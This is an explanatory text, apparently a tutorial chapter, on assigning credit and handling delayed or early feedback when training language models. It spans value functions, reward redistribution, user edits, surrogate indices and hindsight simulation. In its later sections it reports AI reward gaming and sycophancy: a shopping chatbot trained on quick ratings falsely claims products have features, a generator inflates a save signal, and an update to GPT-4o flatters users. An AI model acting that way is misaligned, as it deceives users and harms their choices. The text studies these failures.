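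Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behavior. The method also treats a request for a formal version as a sign that the first draft was a mistake, though the user may have wanted to see a casual one first.

Follow-ups provide no information about the last reply in a conversation, which is where hearts cluster. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the filtered collection had only one reply, so they contributed nothing to training. The method misses users who leave after a perfect answer as well as those who give up in disgust.

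A user's next message also doesn't always concern the reply just before it. Liu and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise something from further back. Feedback can also arrive in a later conversation, as when a job applicant returns after a week to report that the cover letter led to an interview. This feedback is especially informative, but the log records it as the first message of a new conversation, with no earlier reply to credit.

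## Which words earned the rating

Each vote on the example site applies to a whole answer, not to particular words in it. In an answer of 200 tokens, a few may have determined whether it was useful, while most could have been different without readers noticing.

### One score for every token

The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the REINFORCE update for one answer splits into a term for each token:

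$$\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

Every term is multiplied by the same factor. If the answer scores above the baseline, training makes all 200 tokens more likely, including any that spell out a mistake. This evens out over many answers, as it does with ratings of whole conversations.

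Tokens that didn't affect the rating add noise to the update. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the update is a sum of uncorrelated terms, one per step, so its variance grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. In text generation each token is a step, so a 400-token answer needs roughly twice as many samples as a 200-token answer for an equally reliable update. Subtracting a baseline from the rating makes the terms smaller, but the baseline is one number for the whole text, so it can't separate the tokens that mattered from the rest.

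### Value functions

A value function is a baseline that changes as the text goes on. Let $V_k$ be the average final reward over all the ways the generator might continue after token $k$:

$$V_k=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_k\big].$$

$V_0$ depends only on the prompt, and $V_n$ is the reward of the finished text. The advantage of token $k$ is the change it makes in $V$, $\delta_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$. A token that makes no difference to the outcome has an advantage of zero and adds no noise.

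Nobody knows the true values, so PPO relies on the estimates of its value network. That network's mistakes are more dangerous than ordinary noise, because they can push the generator in the wrong direction however many texts it trains on. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a compromise. When the only reward comes at the end and later rewards aren't discounted, their estimate of a token's advantage is

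$$\hat{A}_k=\delta_k+\lambda\,\delta_{k+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{k+2}+\cdots$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, a token gets only its own change, which has little noise but depends entirely on the network's accuracy. At $\lambda = 1$, the changes add up to $r(x,y) - V_{k-1}$. The network is then only a baseline and its errors cause no lasting bias, but each token gets credit or blame for everything that came after it.

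### Reward redistribution

Reward redistribution assigns credit by giving each part of the text a reward equal to the change it makes in the predicted final score. The same can be done with predicted satisfaction in a conversation.

Suppose an answer about the dripping tap has four sentences. The predicted score is 0.50 before the answer and 0.55, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.60 after each successive sentence. Perhaps the second sentence recommends the wrong tool and the third corrects it. The credits are +0.05, −0.25, +0.40 and −0.10, which sum to the total change of +0.10. The table compares these credits with the advantages that the previous methods compute from the same predictions.

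| Sentence | Prediction afterwards | One score for all | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0$, same as redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With $\lambda = 1$, training still makes the mistaken second sentence more probable, because the answer recovered from it.

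Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *RUDDER*, the method that did badly on the video conversations described earlier. They designed it for games and other tasks with late rewards. A network learns from finished episodes to predict the total reward. An error that affects two successive predictions equally cancels out in the difference between them.

Ideally, once rewards are redistributed, the expected future reward is always zero, so a learner can judge an action by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning, a standard way of learning values, needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. RUDDER was exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning on artificial tasks. Among Atari games, it improved PPO's scores most on those where rewards came late.

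### Why the best policy stays the same

The credits for any answer add up to its final score minus the prediction for the prompt alone. That prediction, here 0.50, is the same for every answer to the same prompt, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest total credit. This holds even if every prediction made partway through the answer is wrong.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established the general result, known as potential-based shaping. This method gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. For a text generator, the state is the text so far. They also prove that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some problems. Suppose the site rewarded every rise in the prediction but did not penalize falls. The four-sentence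 answer would receive 0.45, while an answer whose prediction rose steadily from 0.50 to 0.60 would receive 0.10, so the generator would learn to make mistakes in order to correct them.

At $\lambda = 1$, redistribution barely changes the updates. The third sentence gets its own +0.40 plus the −0.10 that follows, which adds up to the +0.30 already in the table. Schulman and colleagues show that, in general, summing all the later shaped rewards gives back the original reward minus a baseline. Redistribution can therefore do more than a baseline only when $\lambda$ is below 1, and then the accuracy of the intermediate predictions matters.

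### Better predictions partway through

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate PPO's value network is on mathematics problems. They estimated the true value at each point by generating 256 continuations from it and counting how many reached the right answer. When the network had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did hardly better than chance for most of training, although a standard measure of its overall fit looked good. Presumably the network could tell easy problems from hard ones, which improves the overall fit but doesn't help to compare two steps in the same solution.

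Their remedy uses the fact that a language model can resume from any point in a text. VinePPO replaces the network's prediction with the average reward of $K$ continuations, normally nine:

$$\hat{V}_k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r\big(x,y^{(j)}\big),$$

where each $y^{(j)}$ starts with the first $k$ tokens of the original text. To save computation, all the tokens in one reasoning step share an advantage. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with a seven-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 and 2.8 times fewer updates, so it needed 3.0 and 1.5 times less time overall.

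A four-sentence answer would need 36 continuations, nine from the start and nine after each of the first three sentences. The estimates are unbiased but rough. With nine right-or-wrong outcomes and a true value of 0.50, the standard error is 0.17, so a credit of +0.05 can be detected only across many answers. A site also can't ask its readers to vote on dozens of continuations, so a reward model would have to score them.

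*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) kept the value network but added to its input up to 32 other answers to the same problem, together with their rewards. The average of those rewards is already a good estimate of $V_0$, and the answers show which lines of reasoning tend to succeed. The input must exclude the rest of the answer being judged, or the network would predict the final reward from the first token onwards and every change in its prediction would be zero. For points in the middle third of an answer, the squared error fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

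The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. The table gives its percentage accuracy on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 9.5% before training to 19.0% after training with GRPO.

| Value network | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| With other answers in its input | 16.6 | 29.3 |

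The better network made no useful difference at $\lambda = 0.99$, where it serves mostly as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, where the updates depend on it completely, accuracy was more than twice as high as with the ordinary network. This is strong evidence that token-level credit can work, but only from a single small model on problems with checkable answers. The result would also be hard to reproduce with votes, because the network needs many rewarded answers to the same prompt and the example site has one answer per question.

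### Using the reward model itself

A site that has a reward model can get credits from it directly, without a better value network or any continuations.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, a method first posted under the name R3HF, read the reward model's score after every token instead of only the last. The credit for a token is the change in that score:

$$c_k=r(x,y_1,\dots,y_k)-r(x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

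In one example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the opening "Yes" gets the most credit. The total is safe for the reason given above, but how it is divided among the words is less certain. A value function predicts how the finished text will score, whereas a reward model scores a fragment as if it were the whole answer. For example, "There are two likely causes" is useless as a complete answer but may be an excellent first sentence. Reward models normally train only on complete texts, so no ratings support their scores for fragments.

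Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the final score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it computes that score. Token $k$ gets credit $\alpha_k\, r(x,y)$, where $\alpha_k$ is its weight and $r(x,y)$ is the final score. The researchers justify this as potential-based shaping, although their potential includes the score of the finished text, which isn't settled halfway through. The method can be justified more simply, because the weights sum to 1 and so every finished text earns the same total as before. But the weights are never negative, so all the credits have the same sign as the final score. In the tap answer, the mistaken second sentence would earn a positive credit like the others.

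Chan and colleagues compared attention-based credit with two alternatives, giving the whole score at the end or spreading it evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Single score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Replies to a single request | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

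On film reviews, attention-based credit reached the single-score method's best level in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. On replies, spreading the reward evenly accounted for about 86% of the gain, although it uses no information about which words mattered. When the researchers forced the generator to write longer reviews, training on a single score often collapsed, while every method that spread the reward remained stable. Much of the benefit can therefore come from giving every token some reward, whether or not the amounts reflect which tokens mattered.

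Li and colleagues found something similar. They added random noise to RED's credits, about as large as the normal variation between them, and adjusted the last token's credit to keep the total the same. RED still beat the single score. Their main results on question answering are below. The last two columns show the trained model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, when GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

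| Base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

RED raised the reward score for all three models, but GPT-4's preference clearly improved only for the oldest model. On summaries, the margin improved for LLaMA and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama 3. Attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO on the questions. The researchers' explanation is that attention weights are a poor guide to what determines the score.

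Other methods divide the score differently. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes SCAR, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the score among sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence. The result for the whole text still determines the direction of the update, so a bad sentence in a good answer again becomes more likely. *ARCA* (2026) lists further variants, including one that takes token rewards from the probability ratios in DPO.

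### Hindsight and written hints

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues compares a reply's probability before and after the generator sees the user's next message. The same comparison works with advice from another model. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), a second language model reads what happened after each step of an attempt, including the reward, and writes advice $f$ for that step. The credit for action $a$ in state $s$ comes from

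$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s,f)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

so an action that becomes less probable in the light of the advice gets less credit.

The researchers tested the method in a tiny world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, which is simple enough that the true advantages can be calculated. With about 10 attempts, the method estimated them as accurately as averaging the outcomes of 1,000 attempts did. On four tasks in BabyAI, a larger grid world, training took about a tenth as many steps as PPO with a language model of similar size. In one of these tasks, the method still worked when 30% of the advice was wrong. However, all these tasks have a short list of possible actions, such as "turn right". The researchers leave assigning credit to single tokens for future work.

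Cursor used a related method on a much larger scale for Composer 2.5, the May 2026 version of its coding agent. One attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the final reward may indicate that something went wrong but doesn't reliably show where. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects the final reward.

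Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool call a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Cursor then trains the model so that its probabilities without the hint move closer to those with it. This training applies only to that turn, while the usual reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor used such hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors. It has not published a separate measurement of their effect, so it is unknown how much they contributed to Composer 2.5's improvement.

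### The reward model's reasons and the reader's

Redistribution divides the reward model's prediction but doesn't show why a reader voted as they did. A reader who upvotes the tap answer for its third sentence casts the same vote as one who upvotes it because it is short.

With RED, the votes don't determine how credit is divided among sentences. Suppose one reward model gives the four-sentence answer running scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.60, while another gives it 0.50 and then 0.60 after every sentence. If both give every finished answer the same score, they fit the votes equally well, but the second assigns all the credit to the first sentence. More votes on finished answers can't show which is right. A true value function avoids this problem because the scores of finished texts determine its values, but it still inherits the reward model's errors about those texts. If the reward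 model overrates jokes, the first words of a joke will get high credit.

The votes contain some information about wording, since answers that name the right tool may get more of them. A good reward model has already learned this from thousands of answers, and dividing its score among the words adds no information. Wiewiora proved a precise version of this point for several learning algorithms in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential included in its initial value estimates.

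Faster learning shortens the wait for ratings only if training uses the ratings directly. When a reward model supplies the scores, needing a third as many saves computing time but doesn't make the next batch of votes arrive sooner. In a live loop like the one for Cursor's Tab, less noisy updates could each require fewer user reactions, which would shorten the cycle. Faster learning also means that the generator exploits the reward model's errors sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although they saw no sign that their method made it worse. In the Llama 3 results for RED, the reward rose much more than GPT-4's preference, which is a reason to watch for this problem.

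### Edits and marked passages

Some feedback does contain the missing information. If a user adds "turn off the water first" to the tap answer before sending it to a flatmate, the edit shows where the answer fell short and what it should have said.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit can train a generator in three ways. Let $y$ be the generated text and $y'$ the edited version.

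- The edited text is a target to imitate, so training maximizes $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$.
- The two texts form a pair for DPO, with $y'$ as the winner.
- The amount of editing is a cost. A model can learn to predict it from $x$ and $y$, and the generator can train to keep it low.

Imitating the edited text works well if users turn a poor draft into a good one, but many will fix only the worst error and leave the rest. Treating the draft and the edited version as a preference pair requires only that the edit was an improvement. The amount of editing measures how much was wrong, but not what the user wrote instead. Misra and colleagues trained a separate generator with each method, plus one that combines the first two, and let a bandit algorithm choose among them based on how much new users edited. In tests on two tasks with simulated users, this approach did better than relying on a single type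 of feedback.

Pairs also solve part of the credit problem automatically. The two texts are identical up to the first edited word, so the DPO loss terms for those shared words cancel and contribute nothing to training. If the user changed only the last sentence, training acts only on that sentence. After an edit in the middle, the terms no longer cancel exactly, even for unchanged words, because those words follow different text in each version.

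*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used programmers' corrections to train a code completion model at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats the code now between those two parts as what the model should have suggested. A second language model cuts this down to the length of one suggestion. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The acceptance rate can also rise because a model makes fewer suggestions, as it did for Tab, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the suggestions improved by that much.

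Missing edits are as ambiguous as missing votes. Misra and colleagues treat an unedited text as one that needed no changes, but in a real log it may be a draft that the user abandoned. Echo partly avoids this ambiguity, because a programmer who rejects a suggestion usually still has to write the code.

A marked passage, such as a sentence that a reader highlights as wrong, shows where the problem is but not what should replace it. Li and colleagues mention earlier work by Wu and colleagues that trained on rewards for short segments of text, and object that people had to label all the segments. But the example site wouldn't need marks on every answer. With a few hundred, it could test its automatic credits, since the sentences that readers mark as wrong should mostly have negative credits. If they don't, the site should keep $\lambda$ close to 1 or go back to one score per answer.

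## Early signals in place of late ones, and ratings given too soon

Most readers of the example site never edit or mark an answer, but many react in smaller ways long before anyone votes, such as by saving the answer, copying part of it or leaving the page at once. If these early signals predict the eventual vote, the site can train on the predicted vote instead of waiting for the real one. A quick thumbs up is also an early signal, because users often give it before they know whether the answer was any good.

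### The surrogate index

Statisticians call an early signal that takes the place of a later outcome a surrogate. A trial of a heart drug may use cholesterol levels as a surrogate, because heart disease takes years to develop. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early signals into a single prediction, which they called the surrogate index:

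$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,].$$

Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ is the set of early signals and $X$ is whatever the site knows beforehand, such as the question. The site estimates $\mu$ from old records, which contain both $S$ and $Y$. It then applies $\mu$ to new answers whose outcome is still unknown.

Suppose readers save 10% of the example site's answers within an hour. In the mature records, 22% of the saved answers eventually got an upvote and 2% of the others did, which averages to the usual 4%. The index is therefore 0.22 for a saved answer and 0.02 for any other. If readers save 15% of a new generator's answers, its predicted upvote rate is 0.15 × 22% + 0.85 × 2% = 5%, and the site can calculate this an hour after publication. To train on the index, the site can use 0.22 and 0.02 as labels in place of the missing votes and fit its reward model with cross-entropy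 as before.

The estimate even looks more precise than the votes. For 1,000 answers its standard error is 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for mature votes, because it leaves out the luck in whether a saved answer goes on to get a vote. But the standard error measures only chance variation, and the prediction can be wrong for other reasons. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. For the example site, they are:

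- The comparison between generators is fair, for instance because the site assigns questions to them at random.
- The text affects the vote only through the early signals. Once the site knows the question and whether a reader saved the answer, knowing which generator wrote it doesn't improve the prediction.
- Saves predict votes for new answers in the same way as they did in the old records.

The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. A confident but wrong answer about the dripping tap might attract as many saves as a correct one, then get fewer votes once readers have tried the repair. The index would score both answers equally. Adding more early signals, such as return visits, helps because readers whose repair failed may come back to the page the same evening.

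More signals don't remove confounding, however. Readers with more free time may save more answers and also vote more often, which would make a save look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding leads a company to overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention.

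### Evidence from online platforms

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change with a positive early effect rarely has a negative late one. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-term measure itself.

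*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested that kind of surrogate on 200 of Netflix's A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product. Conclusions based on 14 days of data agreed with conclusions based on 63 days about 95% of the time. But the surrogate identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit after 63 days, so most of the agreement must come from changes with no clear benefit at either point.

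Learning how early signals relate to the late outcome can matter a lot. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers a company should target. Rules trained to raise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. A rule trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue gave similar results to one trained on the actual revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

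The workshop's participants did name some kinds of change for which reversals are more likely, and one of them is a change to the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues give these examples:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
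| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |
| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

Training a text generator also changes the quality of what users see, so it is one of the exceptions. A site that trained on early engagement could have drawn the wrong conclusion from all four experiments.

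### Spotify's impatient bandits

A system can start with a rough prediction of the final outcome and correct it as more of the outcome arrives. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, built such a system for podcast recommendations at Spotify. Its reward is the number of days on which a listener returns to a show during the 59 days after discovering it. In their data, the median reward for a show is 3.4 days, and a quarter of shows have a reward of at least 4.6. If Spotify waited for the full reward, it would spend two months recommending each new show without knowing whether listeners stay with it.

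The researchers used 8.77 million records of individual listening, covering 200 shows for training and 200 newer ones for testing. From the first set they learned how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day. They then predicted a new show's reward from the days observed so far. With a single early signal $s$, such as the number of return days in the first week, the prediction would be

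$$\hat{r} = \mu_r + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + v/M}\,(\bar{s} - \mu_s).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the averages over past shows, $\bar{s}$ is the new show's average so far, $M$ is its number of listeners, and $v$ measures how much listeners of the same show differ. The variance and covariance are between shows. The full method does the same calculation for all 59 days together.

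Suppose the variance of $s$ is 0.09, its covariance with the reward is 0.27 and $v$ is 1.8. A new show's listeners return on 0.4 more days than usual in the first week. With 20 listeners, the formula predicts 0.6 extra days over the two months, because the increase in so small a sample could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 listeners, it predicts 1.2.

With enough listeners, the first eight days of listening would explain half of the variation in reward between shows, and the first month would explain 95%. The system chooses shows by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each show from the range that its current prediction allows, then recommends the show with the highest draw, so shows with uncertain predictions still get some recommendations.

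McDonald and colleagues compared four versions of the system in simulations that replayed real listening records over 180 days. One waited for the full reward, so it had little information to guide its choices for the first 60 days. Another used only whether a listener returned the day after discovering the show. It did well for about a month, then settled on inferior shows and stopped improving. The version with updated predictions performed much better than both, and came close to an unrealistic version that was given all 59 days of data immediately.

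*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, added a simulation in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. In that simulation, waiting for the full reward was no better than relying on the second day, because many shows had left before the system could use what it had learned. Updating the predictions cut the total loss by more than half. A two-month A/B test on hundreds of millions of users also showed a substantial benefit, and Spotify adopted the method for podcast recommendations. The live system ranks a whole shelf of shows and doesn't explore deliberately, so the test is stronger evidence for the predictions than for the sampling.

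The good results depended on data from past shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the system had learned from that data with an uninformative starting point, it did about as badly as the version that waited. The method therefore needs new shows to resemble old ones. New podcasts mostly do, since a recorded episode doesn't change in response to Spotify's predictions.

### When the generator learns to raise the signal

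A text generator changes in response to its reward. Suppose the example site trains on the surrogate index, and the generator ends a few answers with a suggestion to save them for later. Readers save more of these answers, so training makes the suggestion common. The save rate rises from 10% to 30%, so the predicted upvote rate doubles from 4% to 8%. The answers are no more useful, so the real upvote rate is still 4%.

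The index was accurate when the site fitted it, because readers saved answers they found useful and also tended to upvote them. The suggestion leads readers to save answers they don't find useful, so the old relation between saves and votes no longer holds. Once the new votes have come in, the site will find that only about 9% of saved answers get an upvote, down from 22%. Refitting the index on these records brings its prediction back to 4%. But this takes two weeks, and the generator may have found another way to attract saves by then.

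A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave an example of the same problem that doesn't involve a text generator. A company might find that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, the early measure rises but may no longer predict the late one. Meta's heart reactions may have failed in the same way. People who gave more of them were slightly more likely to keep using the chatbot, but a chatbot can also get hearts by saying goodbye.

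The workshop's participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records, because experiments show what happens when a company deliberately moves the early signal. Even a surrogate learned this way works best for changes like those in the original experiments. Learning one also takes at least as many long experiments as the index has signals, and few companies have run that many. A company with only a few can still use them to check a surrogate. The example site could keep answering a random share of questions with an older generator, then compare the difference in mature votes between the old and new generators with the difference the index predicted.

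### Foresight and hindsight

Ratings themselves can be surrogates for later outcomes. If a user rates advice before acting on it, the rating depends on how the user expects the advice to turn out. A generator can then raise its ratings either by giving better advice or by making users more optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference with two quantities. The foresight value is the benefit that the user predicts at the end of the conversation, and the hindsight value is the benefit that the user has actually received by some later time. If $r_t$ is the benefit at step $t$ after the conversation and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, both have the form

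$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

but the foresight value averages over what the user believes will happen, and the hindsight value averages over what really happens. The generator can influence the user's beliefs directly. It can influence real events only through what the user decides to do.

The number of steps $N$ is the hindsight horizon. Liang and colleagues prove that when we compare two generators by their hindsight value, the measured difference is within

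$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

of the true long-term difference, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. The proof only adds up the greatest difference that could still arise after step $N$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and benefits between −1 and 1, the bound is 6.3 after 10 steps, 0.76 after 30 and 0.09 after 50. It shrinks exponentially, but it guarantees very little at short horizons unless most of the consequences come early. It also assumes that the evaluator sees the true events up to step $N$.

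Waiting for real consequences would bring back the delay, and those consequences could harm people, so the researchers simulate them. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model plays a user who talks to the chatbot, makes a decision, learns the result and only then gives feedback.

### The shopping chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the products' features and has to ask the chatbot. The customer then buys one of three products or nothing. The utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product without the required feature, and 1 for a product with it, or less if the customer cares about price and a cheaper one also has the feature.

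A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customers. It compared conversations from two shops and chose the one with better service. These choices produced 10,000 training pairs for each chatbot. One chatbot trained on choices made right after the conversation. Another trained on choices made after the customer received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met their requirement. A third trained on choices made with complete information. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1.

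| Feedback used in training | Rating, DPO | True utility, DPO | Rating, PPO | True utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After limited information | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After complete information | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The chatbot trained with PPO on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings, but its average customer ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. Since no purchase can have a utility below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight told the customer that none of them had it.

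The gap between rating and utility was wider with PPO than with DPO. PPO generates new answers throughout training, so it has more chances to find whatever raises the rating. Complete information helped only slightly more than limited information, which is encouraging because real customers usually learn only about the product they bought.

### The test with 200 people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot, both trained with DPO. One had learned from immediate feedback and the other from limited hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each version. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

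| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The second ratings differed by more than a point. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims in 80% of the scenarios, and the other made none.

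This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can make a chatbot more honest with real people, but the test was narrow. Participants chose whether to ask about the feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and received replies the chatbot had written in advance. They couldn't type their own questions, so the results don't show what would happen if a customer pressed the chatbot on a doubtful claim. Because the replies were prepared, the 200 participants judged answers in only ten scenarios, which makes the evidence weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. Participants also shopped to requirements the researchers had set, so an unsuitable purchase was probably less painful than a real one would be.

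The simulated consequences were also unusually easy to get right, because a product database shows whether a television has 8K resolution. If someone asks whether to change careers or how to treat a sore back, the simulator has to predict what will happen, and it may make the same mistakes as the generator. A generator trained on those predictions could learn to give advice that works only in the simulation. Liang and colleagues leave other applications, and training with hindsight feedback from real evaluators, to future work.

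### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that it had trained partly on quick ratings from users. On April 25, the company had finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

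OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, alongside changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

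OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. The company still considered the data useful, particularly the thumbs down, which usually means something went wrong. A thumbs up is harder to interpret because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Such tests use measures that include thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and amount of use. Thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, so a good result on them could confirm that training had raised the reward but not that the reward was sound. Some expert testers had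 said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and later called this the wrong decision.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour or personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. For training, it was revising how it collects and uses feedback, in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI did not explain in either account how it would measure that satisfaction or how long it would wait before doing so.

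### Why users reward agreement

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of a common tendency to side with users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which is best read as 49 percentage points because it is close to the average of the differences in three tests. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. The models took the author's side in 51% of these posts. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

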